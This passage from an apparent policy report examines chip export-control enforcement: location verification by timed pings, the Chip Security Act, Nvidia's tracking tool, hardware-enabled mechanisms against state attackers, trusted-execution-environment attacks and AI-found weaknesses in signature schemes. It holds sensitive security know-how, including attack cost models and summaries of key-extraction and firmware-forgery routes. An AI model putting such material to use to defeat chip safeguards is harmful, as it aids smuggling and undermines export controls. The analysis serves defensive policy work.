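- geolocation, which includes GPS, mapping the networks a chip connects to, and timed pings

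Only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

To compare the two remaining methods, pings and inspections, the CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to changes in the model's inputs, though it still depends on the model's structure. The team described the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial", a more guarded verdict than IAPS had reached two years earlier.

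CSET also concluded that location verification has significant shortcomings, which it thinks have received too little attention. CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light in fibre covers 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so small timing errors matter. An alert is only a lead, and CSET wants inspectors to follow it up in person. Verification would also force smugglers to spend money to evade it, but Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling that would deter.

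CSET proposes letting companies first choose any method that meets the criteria, after which BIS could mandate one following a trial period. A single body would track where each chip is supposed to be, including after several resales, because even a perfect measurement is useless if the regulator doesn't know which country to compare it with. A certified third party would run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

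### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a weaker requirement. The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip, using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. Because the requirement applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred, it would do little about chips that smugglers have already delivered.

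The mechanism does not have to be in the chip. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that any of about four options, including ping-based verification, would satisfy the law, and that Commerce chooses among them. Another option is periodic audits, but Rehman objects that owners could hide evidence before a scheduled visit, and argues for random inspections like those used for nuclear material.

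Lawmakers have also relaxed the deadlines. The May 2025 version of the bill allowed 180 days for the basic mechanism, and the newer version allows one year. Commerce now has two years instead of one to assess stronger mechanisms, and may then take up to two more years to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026 on these terms, basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027 and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. Lawmakers also changed "shall" to "may" in the provision on Commerce requiring the stronger mechanisms.

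By early December 2026 the bill's prospects looked good. Faisal reports that Senator Scott's approval was the last it needed to be included in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Leaders expected to release the full package within days, and the chip bill's final wording could still differ from the March text.

Supporters and critics disagree about how much the government would learn. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says companies would keep the location data and alert the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The March text is broader, calling for a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. A long network failure could trigger a report without any evidence of wrongdoing.

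The chip industry's objections are partly technical and partly commercial. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups asked the House committee for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation, according to Transformer. They warned that the tracking requirements could cost too much and still miss their goals. Companies also fear that foreign customers will distrust chips that report their location and buy from Huawei instead. This argument is weaker while Huawei's chips remain well behind Nvidia's in quality and volume, but it gets stronger as Chinese production improves.

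Representative Foster's account of Nvidia's private view undercuts the technical objection. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this, and Foster said he had not asked why the company wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. Even if the account is accurate, it concerns whether Nvidia can build the safeguards, not whether they would withstand an owner who tries to defeat them.

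### Nvidia's own tracking requirement

Within three weeks, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement. It said it would require neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool if they are outside the United States. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia had introduced it in December 2025 to monitor chips across data centres, and it already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it combines data from the servers with measurements of communication delay.

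That makes it harder to argue that tracking is untested, at least among customers who cooperate. The requirement covers businesses like Megaspeed, and Nvidia says it will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. But a shell company that buys chips for resale and then disappears may not be a neocloud, so the requirement may not cover it. Nvidia has not given a start date. It also supplies the tool for tracking the chips it sells, which is the kind of conflict of interest CSET wanted a third party to prevent.

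## Can the protection survive a state-level or AI-assisted attacker?

A government that wants to defeat a HEM can buy chips just to take them apart. The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) raised this problem in a response to the RAND and CNAS proposals. Rohlf compared HEMs to digital rights management, the locks publishers put on films and games, which must also work on a device the attacker already holds.

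CNAS cited the iPhone as a success, and Rohlf agrees that its Secure Enclave, which guards the phone's keys, has largely held up in recent years. But a way around export controls is worth much more to a government than a jailbreak is to a phone hacker, so Rohlf expects the government to spend more on the attack. Its engineers can extract the firmware and search it for flaws, and its spies can target the source code or the devices of the people who write it. Rohlf advises assuming that such an attacker will find and exploit any flaw.

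Under that assumption, a HEM's value depends on how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. If every chip has the same memory bug that lets an attacker run their own code, a single exploit compromises them all. If each chip holds a different key that can be extracted only with custom equipment, the attacker has to repeat the extraction for every chip. Rohlf thinks a defender should require at least this second pattern, where the cost rises in proportion to the number of chips.

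Suppose a government wants to unlock 100,000 chips, and finding a usable flaw costs it $50 million. If the flaw works on all of them through software alone, the attack costs $500 a chip. If each chip also needs $10,000 of laboratory work, the attack costs $10,500 a chip, or $1.05 billion in total. The shipment to Russia that Bloomberg traced implies a price of roughly $37,000 a chip, so the attack would add a little over 1% to the cost of buying the chips in the first case and 28% in the second.

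A large state could afford either. Time might be the tighter limit. If each laboratory bench unlocks one chip a week, 100 benches would need 19 years to unlock 100,000 chips. For a smuggler with only 1,000 chips, finding the flaw would cost $50,000 a chip, more than the chips themselves, unless someone has already found it and is willing to sell it.

### What recent attacks obtained

Since no government has yet imposed a hardware-enabled mechanism of this kind, the best evidence comes from attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs), which rely on similar keys and attestation. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes two attacks from 2025, both of which required physical access. TEE.fail exposed the attestation keys of Intel's server TEEs, SGX and TDX, and Battering RAM exposed secrets held in the encrypted memory of server processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026)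 describes a software-only attack that extracted the root attestation secret of AMD's EPYC Milan server processor, which allowed the researchers to forge reports for any firmware version. Gu and colleagues examined an AI chip, the H100, and found that someone controlling the host computer could read and alter some unencrypted control data without opening the chip. The researchers did not obtain a device key.

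Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, put the cost of physical attacks of this kind at under $1,000. They also note that Intel and AMD both exclude active hardware tampering from the protection they promise for their TEEs.

None of these researchers extracted an H100's fused key, and the 2025 attacks do not transfer directly to the H100. Those attacks targeted a server's plug-in memory modules, whereas the H100's memory is inside the same package as the processor, where probing it risks destroying the chip. Intel's TEEs keep their attestation keys in main memory, but only one security processor inside the GPU can read the H100's fused key.

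Nvidia's confidential mode requires an Intel or AMD trusted execution environment on the host processor. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who breaks into the protected virtual machine there effectively undermines the GPU's protection too. A hardware-enabled mechanism that ran its meter or licence check on the host would have the same weakness. One contained in the GPU's firmware could avoid it, provided the regulator's server checked the GPU's signature directly.

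A leaked root secret would be as damaging on a GPU as on a server processor, because no update could replace a secret burned into the silicon.

The lack of a published attack on the H100's key is only weak evidence that the key is safe. Most of the design is closed, which slows independent researchers more than it slows a state with a semiconductor laboratory. States also have little reason to publish what they find.

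### How defenders reply

A tamper-responsive enclosure is the most direct defense against cheap physical attacks. If flexHEG's enclosure surrounded the whole server, an attacker would have to get past its sensors before reaching the memory modules. But nobody has built a complete flexHEG, so nobody knows how long one would hold out against a state laboratory. Ansari quotes flexHEG's designers as saying that reaching high physical security standards "could take several years".

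Ansari still prefers an enclosure to another of Petrie's designs, which scatters thousands of tiny licence-checking blocks across the chip. Each block has about 40,000 transistors, and Ansari doubts that this leaves enough room for defences against attackers who infer secrets from power use or disturb the voltage to make a check fail. An enclosure lets designers concentrate those defences in one place.

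Inspections need no new technology, and Ansari rates them as deployable now, but they are labour-intensive and a chip may go months between visits. The most demanding audits would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. Researchers cited by Ansari say such audits are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

Since the 2025 attacks require physical access, a verifier could ask for proof that a machine is in a guarded data centre. Rezabek and colleagues built a system on Google Cloud that cross-checks Intel's attestation against a second security module, which the cloud provider certifies. In Sakurai's simpler design, the organisation running a machine signs a certificate for the processor's unique ID, and checking it adds about five milliseconds. An attacker who steals a key from a processor at home cannot pass that processor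 off as one in the data centre, because the certificate names a different ID.

Both systems assume that the data-centre operator is honest. Rezabek and colleagues expect cloud companies to protect their reputations, and Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. The systems could help a regulator who trusts a large cloud company but not its customers. They offer no protection when the owner is the attacker, because the owner would be willing to certify a compromised chip. Inspectors could issue the certificates instead, but each certificate would cover only conditions on the day of the visit.

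Better memory encryption would remove a cause that both 2025 attacks share. Current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, which leaks information. Intel's older consumer version of SGX varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it reduced performance. A fix requires new hardware, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for one. Better memory encryption would also do little to protect the GPU's own memory, which holds data unencrypted while the chip is working on it.

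### Matching the defence to the attacker

Ansari rates each mechanism by how close it is to deployment and covers attackers separately, so the taxonomy has no rating for flexHEG against a state, for example. A few ratings do depend on the attacker. Ansari rates remote attestation built on today's commercial TEEs as "near-term", but a version that could resist a state holding the chips still needs research and development. Workload classification, which uses signs such as power and network use to tell whether a data centre is training AI, has reached 95% accuracy. Ansari considers it deployable where cloud companies cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their workloads.

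On-chip metering, flexHEG and hardware off-switches all still need research and development. For mechanisms built into hardware, Ansari distinguishes three levels of attacker:

| Attacker | Realistic attacks | What the defence should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding fees or reporting | Modified firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in licence checks | Block them with signed firmware and secure start-up, which the H100 already has in some form |
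| Well-resourced groups outside government | Selective physical attacks with commercially available tools | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
| States | Circuit editing, full reverse engineering, back doors planted during manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can detect |

Ansari argues that editing thousands of chips one by one in a laboratory would not be worth the cost, even for a government. Ansari sees a greater danger in a back door planted during design, packaging or manufacturing, because it would spread to a whole production run.

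Rohlf's argument exposes a gap in Ansari's, because a state does not need to edit thousands of chips if it can take ten apart and find a firmware flaw that all of them share. Ansari lists firmware attacks as a threat from companies, but states can use them too, with much larger teams. Ansari's conclusion holds only if the firmware is secure enough that a state has to edit every chip in a laboratory.

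### AI as attacker and as checker

AI mainly reduces the cost of finding a flaw. If it cut that cost in the earlier example from $50 million to $5 million, the software-only attack would fall from $500 to $50 a chip. The cost of the attack that also needs laboratory work would barely change, falling from $10,500 to $10,050 a chip, because a technician would still have to handle every chip. Smaller attackers would gain the most. The smuggler with 1,000 chips would pay $5,000 a chip for a software flaw, which is well worth paying for hardware that costs $37,000.

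Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (July 2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Chip designers can use such models to look for flaws before an attacker does. Ansari also cites a simpler automated tool that rediscovered flaws in small embedded TEEs that people had previously found by hand.

A stronger approach is to prove that the firmware meets its specification for every possible input. AI can help write such proofs, and a computer can check them. But a proof is useful only if its theorem states the right property. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, makes this point about proofs of AI-found attacks on ciphers, and adds that human experts often have to check the theorem's wording. Similarly, a proof that the chip halts when its meter reaches zero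 does not rule out an attacker disturbing the voltage so that the meter stops counting.

Designers have the source code, and a small open-source guarantee processor would give them far less code to check than a whole GPU. But they must get the start-up code right before the factory builds it permanently into the chip. Attackers can keep looking for flaws with each new AI model for as long as the chip remains in use.

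### AI-found weaknesses in cryptography

Even perfect firmware would not help if an attacker could forge the signatures it checks. AI has begun to find weaknesses in the mathematics of signature schemes as well as in the devices that use them.

The clearest case is HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist future quantum computers. It was a candidate for standardisation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and experts had reviewed it for two years. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working largely alone for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry that roughly halves the scheme's effective key strength. Breaking the smallest test version should have taken about 2^64 operations, but the new attack needs only about 2^38, 67 million times fewer. The computing time cost around $100,000. HAWK's designers confirmed the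 flaw and withdrew the scheme, which no production system had been using.

AI has also contributed to attacks on RSA, an older scheme whose security depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle GPUs to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in September 2026. *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two months later, DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures and factor keys for 1,024-bit RSA with fewer resources. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. This work threatens devices that still use old, short RSA keys, but not the elliptic-curve keys that identify Nvidia's chips.

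A more recent discovery might affect those keys. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each had separately used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

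Johnson (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government have not explained whether the flaws weaken the affected standards or break them completely (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*). People online have speculated about both RSA and elliptic curves. Anyone could run the attack on HAWK and see whether it recovered a key, but outsiders cannot test these flaws because the companies are withholding their methods.

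Anthropic had published work on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, one of them ML-KEM, which computers use to agree on a shared secret key. The joint statement describes this work as unrelated to the undisclosed findings. Johnson reports that the weaknesses are not serious enough to stop anyone from using the algorithms.

### Whether chips can change their signatures

Elliptic-curve signatures are common in this hardware. Nvidia uses them for the H100's identity key, and AMD's EPYC processors sign attestation reports with one version, ECDSA, as Shen and Qin describe. Petrie's scattered off-switches would also use ECDSA. Outsiders have a harder time establishing which scheme protects the H100's firmware, because Nvidia keeps most of the start-up process closed. A large enough quantum computer could break both elliptic-curve signatures and RSA, which is why NIST has been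 standardising replacements.

An attacker who could forge the manufacturer's signature would not need to do the laboratory work in the cost example for any of the 100,000 chips. An attacker who could calculate a chip's private key from its public key could also defeat location pings, just as if they had copied the key out of the chip.

Chips already sold could only partly switch to new signatures. Licences are the easiest to change, since a firmware update could replace both the regulator's public key and the signature scheme. The identity key is harder to change because the factory has burned it into fuses. New firmware might create a post-quantum key alongside it, but Nvidia would have to register the new key while the old one could still be used to prove which chip the new one came from.

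The first firmware check is permanent, so anyone who can forge the signature it checks could replace the updated firmware with their own. TEEs in general have the same limitation, according to Ansari, because the owner has to replace the hardware if a cryptographic method built into it becomes obsolete. Petrie's off-switches would be particularly exposed, since their public keys are also fixed in permanent memory. Gu and colleagues describe a separate controller on some boards that also checks the GPU's first firmware. Upgrading that controller might protect a cloud customer, but an owner with physical access to the board could try to bypass it.

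Any switch to a new kind of signature also has to happen before forging the old kind becomes practical. The chip checks updates using the old kind, so once attackers can forge it, the chip will accept fake updates as well as genuine ones.

On 2 December, the US government called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, endorsed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Nvidia, AMD and Intel were not among them. These chip makers may still be making the change, but the statement commits none of them to a date. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. New chips with post-quantum start-up checks would take years to replace the ones already in data centres.

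HAWK's failure is also a reason not to rely on a single new scheme. Designers could require two signatures on the first piece of firmware, one elliptic-curve and one post-quantum, so that an attacker would have to break both. The extra check would use some permanent memory and slow start-up slightly, and designers would have to include it before manufacture.
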